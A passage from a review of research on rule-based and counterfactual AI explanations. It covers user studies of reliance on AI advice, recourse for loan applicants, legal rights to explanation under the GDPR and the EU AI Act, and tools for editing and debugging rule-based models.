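With $q$ at two thirds, following the advice 12 percentage points more often would raise the share of correct decisions by only four points, because people would gain eight points from following correct advice and lose four from following wrong advice. The experiment found small, insignificant improvements in decisions, about what we would expect if the explanations persuaded people without helping them tell good advice from bad.

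The researchers also invented the system and wrote the explanations themselves, so the rules were exactly true of it. Rules from Anchors or a surrogate model often aren't exactly true of the system they explain, so they could easily do worse.

### A missing rationale or a forgotten threshold?

Van der Waa and colleagues believe the main problem was that the explanations gave a threshold but not the reason for it. Several participants made the same complaint, and many said they found it hard to apply what they had learned to new situations. However, no group was given the reason for a threshold, so the experiments can't show that it would have helped.

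The researchers also suggest that the task may have been too intuitive. People without explanations found the decisive factor almost 70% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three. Most people can probably guess that alcohol matters more than mood. This left less for them to learn from an explanation, but it can't fully account for the results, because rules did help people find the factor.

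Another possibility is that the practice was too short. Eighteen situations, if evenly spread, give about three for each factor that mattered. Remembering that temperature can be decisive is easier than remembering the 26-degree threshold, which people need for prediction. This would explain why rules helped people find the decisive factor but not predict the advice. It also fits *Rules or Weights?*, in which people did much better with a decision tree in view than from memory. A missing rationale explains the pattern less well, because people who remember a threshold can apply it without knowing the reason for it. The groups were also small enough that the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement in prediction.

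Memory is a weaker explanation for the second experiment, where the rule was on the screen. Participants had to notice that the system's threshold was wrong, and a general rationale might not have been enough for this. Someone who knows that exercise lowers blood sugar can see why an active person needs less insulin, but not whether the limit should be 17 minutes of exercise, which was correct, or 20, which the system used. Participants could learn the correct limit only from the feedback during practice.

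### Loan decisions with four kinds of explanation

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) used a real model and a larger sample. Most of the 288 participants had little experience with loans. Each decided on eight loan applications after eight practice cases with feedback. One group worked without AI. A second saw the AI's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its overall accuracy of 83%. Four more groups saw the same information plus one kind of explanation each: similar applicants, SHAP weights, a rule from Anchors or three counterfactual cases. Participants earned a small bonus for each correct decision.

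The AI was wrong about three of the eight applicants because the researchers deliberately included more errors than usual. No type of explanation improved accuracy by the strict threshold they had set in advance (p < .01). Counterfactual explanations came closest (p = .015), followed by weights (p = .035). The paper reports no such tendency for rules. In follow-up analyses, counterfactual explanations made people more likely to follow the AI when it was right, although people found them harder to understand than weights.

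Participants ranked the explanations second in importance for their decisions, after the applicant's details and ahead of the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy. In comments on the rules, twelve people called them useful and easy to understand, while another twelve found them hard to understand or missed the reasoning behind them. One participant used the rule to check their own evaluation of the application.

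The results for individual applicants, which combine the groups, show how poorly people judged the advice.

| AI's advice | AI's stated confidence | Applicants | Participants who followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | High | 2 | 85% and 90% |
| Right | Low | 3 | 44%, 56% and 71% |
| Wrong | Low | 1 | 72% |
| Wrong | High | 2 | 73% and 85% |

On average, participants followed the AI's advice 77% of the time when it was wrong and 69% of the time when it was right. About 52% of their decisions were correct, whereas always following the AI would have given 62.5%. These results depend partly on the cases used. Three of the five correct predictions came with low confidence, which made participants less likely to follow them, and the same applicants may have misled both the model and the participants. The combined figures don't show whether people who saw rules did better or worse than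 the rest.

### Liking rules and using them

*The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (Chae, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a second loan experiment, in which 179 people judged four applications, each before and after seeing an explanation. The explanations were rules from Anchors, weights from LIME or counterfactuals. The AI was right about two of the four applications.

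Rules got the highest ratings for satisfaction and ease of understanding, but they had no significant effect on how often people made correct decisions (p = .689) or agreed with the AI (p = .717). The averages in the paper imply that people in the rule group followed wrong advice 72% of the time both before and after they saw the rules, so the rules didn't help them notice mistakes or mislead them further. For right advice, the figure rose only from 89% to 91%.

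Weights made people agree with the AI less often. Counterfactual explanations did best, adding an average of 0.31 correct decisions out of four (p = .002), but this result is doubtful. It came mostly from people who had read that the AI was 63% accurate. After seeing the explanations, they reportedly averaged 2.84 correct decisions and agreed with the AI 3.48 times. These figures can't both be right, because only two of the four pieces of advice were correct. People who agreed 3.48 times must have followed wrong advice at least 1.48 times, which leaves at most 2.52 correct decisions. The study also had no group that decided twice without an explanation, so some of the changes may have come from looking at the case a second time.

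Earlier work also found that users can like rules without benefiting from them. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) compared deductive explanations, which apply a general rule to the case, with explanations based on examples. Most participants preferred the AI that gave rules (63%) and trusted it more (65%), but when the AI was right, they performed about equally well with either kind of explanation.

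### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

There is some evidence that rules mislead people less than examples do. Cau and Spano cite an earlier experiment on stock trading in which people over-relied on a wrong but confident AI more with examples than with rules or weights. This fits the insulin study, where examples had the clearer persuasive effect, although they did not differ significantly from rules. The length of a rule may also matter. Van der Waa and colleagues cite a study of medical decision support in which explanations with too many factors encouraged over-reliance, while those with too few led people to rely on themselves.

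Studies of other formats suggest that explanations often persuade people without improving their judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), plain-language explanations raised the share of people who followed right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, about as many people overruled it with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). The explanations' effect on whether people followed advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice, so the paper warns against concluding that they helped people tell right advice from wrong. Decisions can still improve if the AI is usually right, as the formula above shows.

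*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found a similar pattern among people with no experience of AI. Text explanations persuaded them to switch to the AI's answer in 76.7% of cases where they had been wrong and the AI was right, and in 73.3% of cases where the AI was wrong. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) cites research in which people became overconfident after reading explanations that contained no useful information.

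Other information on the screen can matter more than the explanation. In Cau and Spano's experiment, high AI confidence strongly increased reliance on the AI, and confidence was high for two of the model's three mistakes. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, report that high confidence scores increased trust among 28 healthcare professionals working on breast cancer cases, but also led to over-reliance and less accurate diagnoses.

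### What experts do with explanations

The little evidence on rules themselves is negative, although experts could be expected to benefit more from them because they have more knowledge to check an explanation against. Jung, Zerlik and colleagues (2026), in *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, showed four intensive care physicians mock-ups of several explanations. One was a simplified if-then rule approximating how a system might choose ventilator settings, which the physicians could also view as a decision tree.

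Three of the four physicians found the rule easy to understand, and the fourth gave no answer. But all four considered it unsuitable for clinical work and wanted it removed. They thought it would make the system look simpler than it was and feared that inexperienced colleagues would learn unvalidated rules from it. Two wrote that it gave a "false" sense of security, and a third that it possibly did. These objections to a surrogate rule are reasonable, but they are the opinions of four people from one research group, and the study did not test anyone's decisions. It also provides little evidence about rules that are part of the model itself.

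*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) did test clinicians' decisions, but with explanations that showed feature weights instead of rules. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients, first alone, then with the AI's advice, and finally with the advice and an explanation. An expert panel set the reference doses.

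| | No AI | AI advice | AI advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in units of insulin | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence out of 10 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 8.5 |

The explanations did not significantly reduce errors compared with the advice alone. The clinicians saw the same patients each time, at least a week apart, so some of the improvement could come from repetition. Only the less experienced clinicians became significantly more accurate than they were without AI, but both groups became more confident.

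He and colleagues also gave the clinicians faulty explanations for ten cases, made by shuffling the weights among the features. The benefit from explanations, measured by accuracy and confidence together, shrank or reversed. Junior clinicians, who had the most to gain from good explanations, were especially vulnerable because they were less able to spot faulty ones.

In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), senior clinicians checked the AI's output more actively than juniors did. Clinicians could compare the features that were important to the AI's output with what they knew about the disease, and one chief physician used the tool to confirm her own reasoning. The clinicians' confidence rose significantly, but their diagnostic accuracy did not.

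An explanation can also distract people from what it is supposed to help them check. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked the eye movements of experts who plan nurses' shifts. When the AI gave explanations, the experts spent more time looking at those and less at the shift plan itself, but they accepted its recommendations about as often as before. The study concludes that reading the explanation partly replaced checking the plan.

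### Why a correct rule can come with wrong advice

A rule explains how the system reached its advice, so it can be correct even when the advice is wrong. In the second insulin experiment, the rule shown at 28 degrees correctly gave the system's threshold as 31, but the threshold should have been 26. Someone who knew only the rule could not notice the error, and the wrong threshold looked as exact as a right one.

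Rules that allow exceptions can give opposite predictions for the same case. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeated the setup of the original Anchors experiments, with three datasets and four kinds of model, and found such conflicts in every combination of dataset and model.

A rule's precision helps with this problem, but users can easily misunderstand the number. It measures how often the model's decisions agree with the rule, not how often the model is right. Cau and Spano required a precision of at least 95% and displayed the figure next to each rule, and the AI was still wrong about three of the eight applicants. Suppose 400 applicants meet the conditions in Anna's rule and the model approves all of them, so the rule's precision is 100%. If 40 of them later fail to repay, only 90% of the approvals were right. If 200 fail to repay, only 50% were right, but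 the precision is still 100%. A loan officer needs to know both the rule's precision and the share of approvals that were right, which requires records of what happened to earlier applicants.

Even a good record for the group doesn't show that the advice is right for an individual. An officer may know that Anna's employer is about to close, which isn't one of the model's inputs. The rule can help the officer notice this gap by showing that the decision was based on Anna's current income, but the officer has to know that this income won't last.

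It also helps to know what should count in a decision. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) reports studies with 818 non-experts on displays that explain loan decisions, including anchors. The better people understood a biased model, the less they trusted it, mainly because they were more likely to notice the bias. People don't need to be experts in lending to object to a model that uses a discriminatory feature. This result is more hopeful than those on accuracy, but it concerns trust in the model, not whether people reject the right pieces of advice. The studies also covered several kinds of display, so they don't show that rules are especially good at exposing bias.

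Finally, a user needs to know why the threshold was chosen. The lender might require £30,000 because people who earn less have often defaulted, because repayments would take up too much of a lower income, or because a manager picked a round number. The rule is the same in all three cases, but the officer should treat an applicant with £29,500 differently in each. If the concern is affordability, an applicant who pays no rent may be a safe exception. If the threshold comes from past defaults, the officer should ask how much the default rate changes around £30,000. If a manager just picked a round number, the officer can learn almost nothing from the £500 shortfall about whether the applicant will repay.

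## What do users need who want to change, contest or correct a decision?

Users need different information depending on whether they want to change, contest or correct a decision. After being refused a loan, Carla, who has a low income and no guarantor, might try to qualify next time or argue that the refusal was a mistake. The lender's staff might also decide that the model is at fault and correct it.

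### Changing the decision

Carla's rule is "income is below £30,000 and there is no guarantor, so the model refuses". She would get the loan if either condition changed, but a rule doesn't show which of its conditions are necessary for the refusal in a particular case.

The rule also doesn't show which change is feasible. Carla may not know anyone willing to be her guarantor, and the rule doesn't show how she could earn more or what else in her application would change if she did. Researchers use the term "recourse" for action a person can take to get a different decision.

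A counterfactual explanation has a similar gap, although it looks better suited to this. Carla's assumes that her income rises to £30,000 while everything else stays the same, which she may have no way to achieve. In *Algorithmic Recourse* (2021), Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera object that such explanations describe where a person has to end up, but not how to get there. They propose searching for actions instead, and calculating all the effects of each action before running the model again. Their paper also includes the bank example that Beckers uses, in which a higher income raises savings too. That side effect helps the applicant, but other side effects can do harm.

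Suppose a second lender gives one point for every £1,000 of income and two points for every year in the current job, and approves anyone with at least 40 points. Carla earns £26,000 and has been in her job for five years, so she has 36 points. Another £4,000 of income would get her approved if nothing else changed. But if she gets it by moving to a new employer, she loses the 10 points for her time in the job.

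| What Carla does | Points for income | Points for time in job | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 | 10 | 36 | refused |
| Gets a £4,000 raise from her employer | 30 | 10 | 40 | approved |
| Takes a new job at £30,000 | 30 | 0 | 30 | refused |
| Takes a new job at £40,000 | 40 | 0 | 40 | approved |
| Stays two more years on the same pay | 26 | 14 | 40 | approved |

The new job at £30,000 gives her exactly the income in the counterfactual explanation and leaves her further from a loan than before. To avoid such advice, a program has to look for

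$$A^* = \arg\min_A \; \text{cost}(A) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x_A) = \text{approve},$$

where $A$ is a set of actions and $x_A$ is Carla's application after those actions and all their effects. Calculating $x_A$ requires a causal model of how her features affect each other.

That model is trivial here, because a new job resets time in the job by definition. How a raise would affect someone's savings is much harder to know. Karimi and colleagues proved in *Algorithmic Recourse under Imperfect Causal Knowledge* (2020) that nobody can guarantee recourse without the true equations. A lender that knows only which features affect which can still choose actions that will probably work.

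Carla could also do the calculation herself if the lender gave her its complete scoring rules. She knows that a new job would reset her time in the job, and she probably knows better than the lender whether her employer would give her a raise. This is a reason to show people the whole rule set when it is short enough to read. But she couldn't learn from the rules whether she could afford the repayments.

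### What advice about changes takes for granted

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) identify four assumptions behind explanations that pick out a few features for a person to act on. All four could fail for Carla.

- **A change in a feature corresponds to a clear action.** "Find a guarantor" is something Carla can try to do. "Have an income of £30,000" is a result that she could reach by several routes, and the table shows that they don't all work.
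- **The training data shows how hard each change is.** Many methods measure a change against how much the feature varies among applicants. But finding a guarantor may take one phone call for someone with wealthy parents and be impossible for someone else.
- **The features matter only for this decision.** A second job might get Carla the loan but leave her without childcare or cost her a welfare benefit.
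- **The model is stable, monotonic and has two outcomes.** The lender could raise its threshold while Carla is looking for work. In a model that isn't monotonic, improving a feature too much could count against her. And if the lender also sets interest rates, she could qualify for a loan she can't afford.

A lender could give better advice if it knew more about Carla's life. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox in this, since explanations meant to respect people's autonomy would then require the lender to intrude on it. They also point out that whoever chooses which features to highlight has a lot of power over what people do next.

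### Explanations in a smart home

Smart homes are a good place to compare rules with counterfactual explanations, because their automation often consists of if-then rules and people can usually change something straight away. In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) built a program that explains such systems and tested its explanations on 17 people they knew personally. Participants saw six puzzling scenes in a home or office and, for each one, ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual explanation and no explanation.

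The causal explanations were similar to rules. One was that a speaker was on because there was no meeting in a meeting room and the social room was not empty. The counterfactual version was that the speaker would be off if there were a meeting in a meeting room.

Neither kind of explanation was a clear favourite overall. People tended to prefer causal explanations under time pressure and counterfactual ones when they wanted to change the situation. On average, they rated the language of the causal explanations much clearer (4.24 against 2.94) but the content of the counterfactual ones slightly more useful (3.65 against 3.53). These are the stated preferences of a small group, and nobody had to fix anything, so the study doesn't show which kind helps people solve a problem.

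When a system does nothing, there may be no rule to show the user. In one scene, a speaker stayed off when the user expected it to come on. The causal explanation was that "no rule was executed", which is correct but useless. The counterfactual explanation was that the speaker would be on if there was no meeting.

To avoid useless advice, the program also favors changes that users can make themselves, rejects explanations with more than three changes, and simulates which other rules a change would trigger. This simulation is a simple version of what Karimi and colleagues recommend, and it is feasible because the program has access to all the rules of the house.

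Even so, the paper's main example is flawed. Alice wants her living room dark, but the lamp is on. Two rules turn it on, one because it is after 5 p.m. (priority 4) and the other because the sun has set (priority 2). Two other rules would turn it off, one if it is sunny (priority 1) and the other if the room is empty (priority 3). Alice can't change the weather or the time, so the explanation is that the lamp would have been off if the room had been empty. That doesn't help someone who wants to sit in the dark. It also seems to be false, because one of the rules that turn the lamp on outranks the empty-room rule whether high or low numbers take precedence.

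### Ranges instead of single values

Most counterfactual explanations give one altered case, such as Carla with an income of exactly £30,000. If she then earns £33,000, she has to assume that a higher income is at least as good. An interval counterfactual instead gives a range for each feature, such as "any income from £30,000 upwards". This is close to a rule for the decision she wants, but it starts from her own case.

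Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested interval counterfactuals on 236 people who estimated house prices with an AI's help. One group got no explanation, and the others got feature weights, single counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. When they could see the AI's prediction, people who got intervals made significantly smaller errors than those who got no explanation. Neither of the other two formats had a significant effect.

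The differences between the three types of explanation were not significant, although the paper describes the result as clear superiority for intervals. The explanations also didn't help people predict the AI's figures for new houses. People who got intervals left the decision to the AI more often when they could see all the information about a house, and people generally made larger errors when they relied on themselves. The improvement in the first task could therefore have come from staying closer to the AI's figure rather than understanding it better. The experiment didn't test whether intervals are better for recourse, because no one in it tried to raise the price of a house.

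### Contesting the decision

If Carla wants to contest the refusal, she needs to know the criteria the lender applied, including those she can't change. If the model used her sex, for example, she should object to that. A program that gives advice, however, has good reason to leave out age or sex, because nobody can act on them.

The criteria also help her find mistakes in her data. Suppose her brother signed as guarantor and the lender failed to record it. The counterfactual explanation about her income would not reveal this, but the rule would, because it includes "there is no guarantor".

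In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) clarified what information the GDPR entitles people to about the logic of automated decisions. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman in Austria a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the CJEU, the information she received showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the result.

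*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on its judgment, states that a company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that people can understand which of their data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell them to what extent different data would have led to a different result. Handing over the algorithm alone is not enough, and according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the judgment, neither is describing every step. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

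The court did not prescribe a format, but a short, accurate rule with its thresholds would fit these requirements well, especially alongside a counterfactual explanation. A long printed list of rules could fail because it is unintelligible, and a rule from a surrogate could fail because it may not describe the procedure the company actually applied. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted more, including the formula, the woman's value for each factor and the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value. Those intervals are much like the conditions of a rule.

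Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives a separate right to people who suffer a serious adverse effect from a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. They can ask the organisation using the system for clear and meaningful explanations of the AI's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. A rule can cover the main elements, but no explanation of the model can show what role the model played, such as whether an officer reviewed Carla's case or just approved the model's output.

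It is not entirely clear when people can use this right. *Article 86*, an online edition of the text from before a recent amendment, gives a starting date of 2 August 2026. The law firm Reed Smith notes in *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026) that the amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026. According to a summary by another law firm, Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the amendment postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment and essential services. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so read literally, it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines those is in the postponed part, so people may be unable to rely on it before December 2027.

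Krutský, Němeček and colleagues, in *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI*, note that experts also dispute whether the Act requires explanation methods at all. They recommend choosing a method by its audience. For people affected by a decision, they prioritise explanations that are intuitive and suggest actions, because they assume these people mainly want to know how to change the decision. The CJEU, however, sees the main purpose of the GDPR right as enabling people to express their view and contest the decision. An explanation ideal for one purpose can be poor for the other, as the example of Carla's sex shows.

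American law requires less detail. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons, or tell applicants that they can ask for them. It can't just say that the applicant missed the qualifying score. But the official commentary lets a lender write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short, and says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

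The commentary also accepts choosing the reasons simply by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose that at the second lender those people average 32 points for income and 8 for time in the job. Carla has 26 and 10, so her notice would give income as the reason. This is a basic feature attribution with no threshold, and it could easily lead her to look for a new job paying £30,000.

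| Law | What the person must receive | Format that fits |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Which data the company used, and how | An accurate short rule, ideally with a counterfactual explanation |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | A rule for the main elements, plus an account of what people did |
| US credit law | The specific principal reasons | A short list of features |

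### Explanations to pass on

People who contest a decision usually have to persuade somebody else, so it helps if they can repeat the explanation or put it in a letter. This was one of the strengths of rules in interviews that Jin and colleagues held in the Vancouver area in 2019 with 32 people who had no technical knowledge of AI. The participants looked at cards showing twelve kinds of information about an AI system and chose the most useful ones for purposes such as checking a diabetes risk or pricing a house.

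Several participants liked rules because the text read like a person's explanation and was more exact than a picture. Jin and colleagues conclude that rules suit conversations and written reports. Decision trees contain much the same information, but people found them harder to pass on. One participant said a tree was not natural language and would be hard to explain to family. Another wanted a written report to refer to because it would feel more official and create a "paper trail".

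Rules quickly lost their appeal as they got longer, but a short rule could be too vague. One participant complained that a rule for identifying a bird "could apply to so many other birds". Some participants suggested showing only the part of the rules that concerned their own case.

Participants considered counterfactual examples the most direct format for improving a result, such as the price of a house. They looked for features they could control, and many assumed without good grounds that changing these would change the real outcome. The cards contained made-up content, so the interviews show which formats people expected to find useful but not whether those formats worked.

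Some participants also misunderstood what the rules were. They thought that people had written them as instructions for the AI.

### Correcting the model by editing its rules

That misunderstanding is fairly close to how some newer tools work. If a model consists of rules, a developer can correct it by changing a threshold or deleting a condition. When the rules belong to a surrogate for a neural network, editing them changes only the surrogate. CoExplain, a tool presented in *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026), carries such edits over into the network.

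CoExplain first fits a small decision tree to the network and shows it as a flowchart. When a user edits the tree, the program converts the new version into an equivalent network, in which each threshold becomes an adjustable number in the first layer. The user can then ask for improvements. In the cautious mode, the program retrains only the thresholds, so that "age at least 38" might become "age at least 40". In the bolder mode, it can also add, remove and rearrange conditions. To keep the result close to what the user wrote, training minimises

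$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{data}} + \lambda_b \mathcal{L}_{\text{behaviour}} + \lambda_t \mathcal{L}_{\text{topology}}.$$

The first term measures errors on the training data. The second measures how much the new tree's predictions differ from those of the user's tree, and the third estimates how many edits separate the two trees. Users set the weights $\lambda_b$ and $\lambda_t$ with sliders.

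Chen and colleagues tested CoExplain on 43 people from a university, mostly without specialist knowledge. Fifteen could only read the AI's rules, 14 could edit them by hand, and 14 used CoExplain. The three tasks were predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease. In each task, the researchers created a conflict by training the AI on one part of the data and giving participants a guideline rule based on a different part.

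| | Read only | Edit by hand | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI's output, income | 77.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| Correct predictions of the AI's output, house prices | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Correct predictions of the AI's output, heart disease | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| AI's accuracy on the kind of data it was trained on | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| AI's accuracy on the kind of data behind the guideline | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
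| Edits separating the AI's rules from the guideline | 13.7 | 3.1 | 6.6 |

The first three rows are for predictions with the rules in view. People who could edit the rules did much better at these, and Chen and colleagues attribute this to active learning. A simpler explanation is that these people were predicting a model they had largely written themselves. One of them said, "I know the rule well because I created it." The people who could only read the rules had to predict an unfamiliar model that conflicted with the guideline they had just seen. The experiment therefore doesn't show that editing helps people understand a model that someone else built and that can't be changed.

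Editing by hand also lowered the AI's accuracy on its original kind of data by 19 percentage points, and CoExplain recovered about half of that. The edits are a correction if the lender's old records no longer represent its applicants and an expert knows what has changed, but they make the model worse if the records are still representative. The higher averages on the guideline data are less certain, because the overall difference between the three groups was not significant.

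In an earlier study with 14 people, most participants preferred rules that made sense to them over more accurate ones. One said that the more she focused on accuracy, "the less I used logic". Participants also found it hard to choose thresholds, and CoExplain's suggestions are most useful for this. Its users finished editing in 3.4 minutes on average, compared with 7.2 minutes by hand. They accepted about 90% of the suggested edits, which could mean the suggestions were good or people didn't check them closely.

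The usual way to correct a model is to label more examples and retrain it. Chen and colleagues estimate that for heart disease, matching CoExplain's result this way would require labeling 148 cases, which would take about 16 minutes. The comparison used simulated labels from the guideline rule, so it assumes the guideline is right. The trees in the study had at most four levels, and nobody knows how well people would edit several hundred rules, where changing one can affect many others.

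### Finding the faulty rule

A developer has to find out which rule is wrong before editing anything. *Explainability-Driven Quality Assessment for Rule-Based Systems* (Seneviratne, Capuzzo and Van Woensel, 2025) presents a tool for this that produces four kinds of explanation. The paper demonstrates it on a loan system that refuses anyone whose monthly debt payments are at least 35% of their income. One applicant, Alex, earns $5,000 a month and pays $2,000 towards debts, so his ratio is 40%.

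A trace gives the whole chain of reasoning, including the rules that calculate the ratio and compare it with the limit, while a contextual explanation gives only the last step. A contrastive explanation lists the differences between Alex and Charlie, who got a loan. A counterfactual explanation is based on the most similar approved applicant and suggests that Alex become more like them.

The trace is the most useful of the four for checking the system, because it contains the threshold and shows where each number came from. A developer who thinks 35% is too strict can see what to change. The simplified contextual explanation is that Alex is not eligible because he is a person and has a ratio of 0.4. Being a person is a condition of the rule, but it doesn't distinguish Alex from anybody else, and the explanation leaves out the 35% limit.

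The counterfactual explanation is misleading in a different way. It compares Alex with Charlie, who pays $1,000 a month towards debts and has a credit score of 700 to Alex's 680. But the system refused Alex only because of his ratio, so his credit score doesn't need to change. He also doesn't need to halve his payments, because the limit is $1,750 (35% of $5,000) and reducing them by just over $250 would be enough. Alex could work this out from the trace, but not from the comparison with Charlie.

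Seneviratne and colleagues did not test the tool on users. The tool works best when the fault is in a rule that the system applied. If the lender forgot to write a rule about guarantors, the trace for a refused applicant with a guarantor would look correct. A developer would notice the omission only by knowing that guarantors should count, or by comparing the system's decisions with cases that an expert has judged independently.
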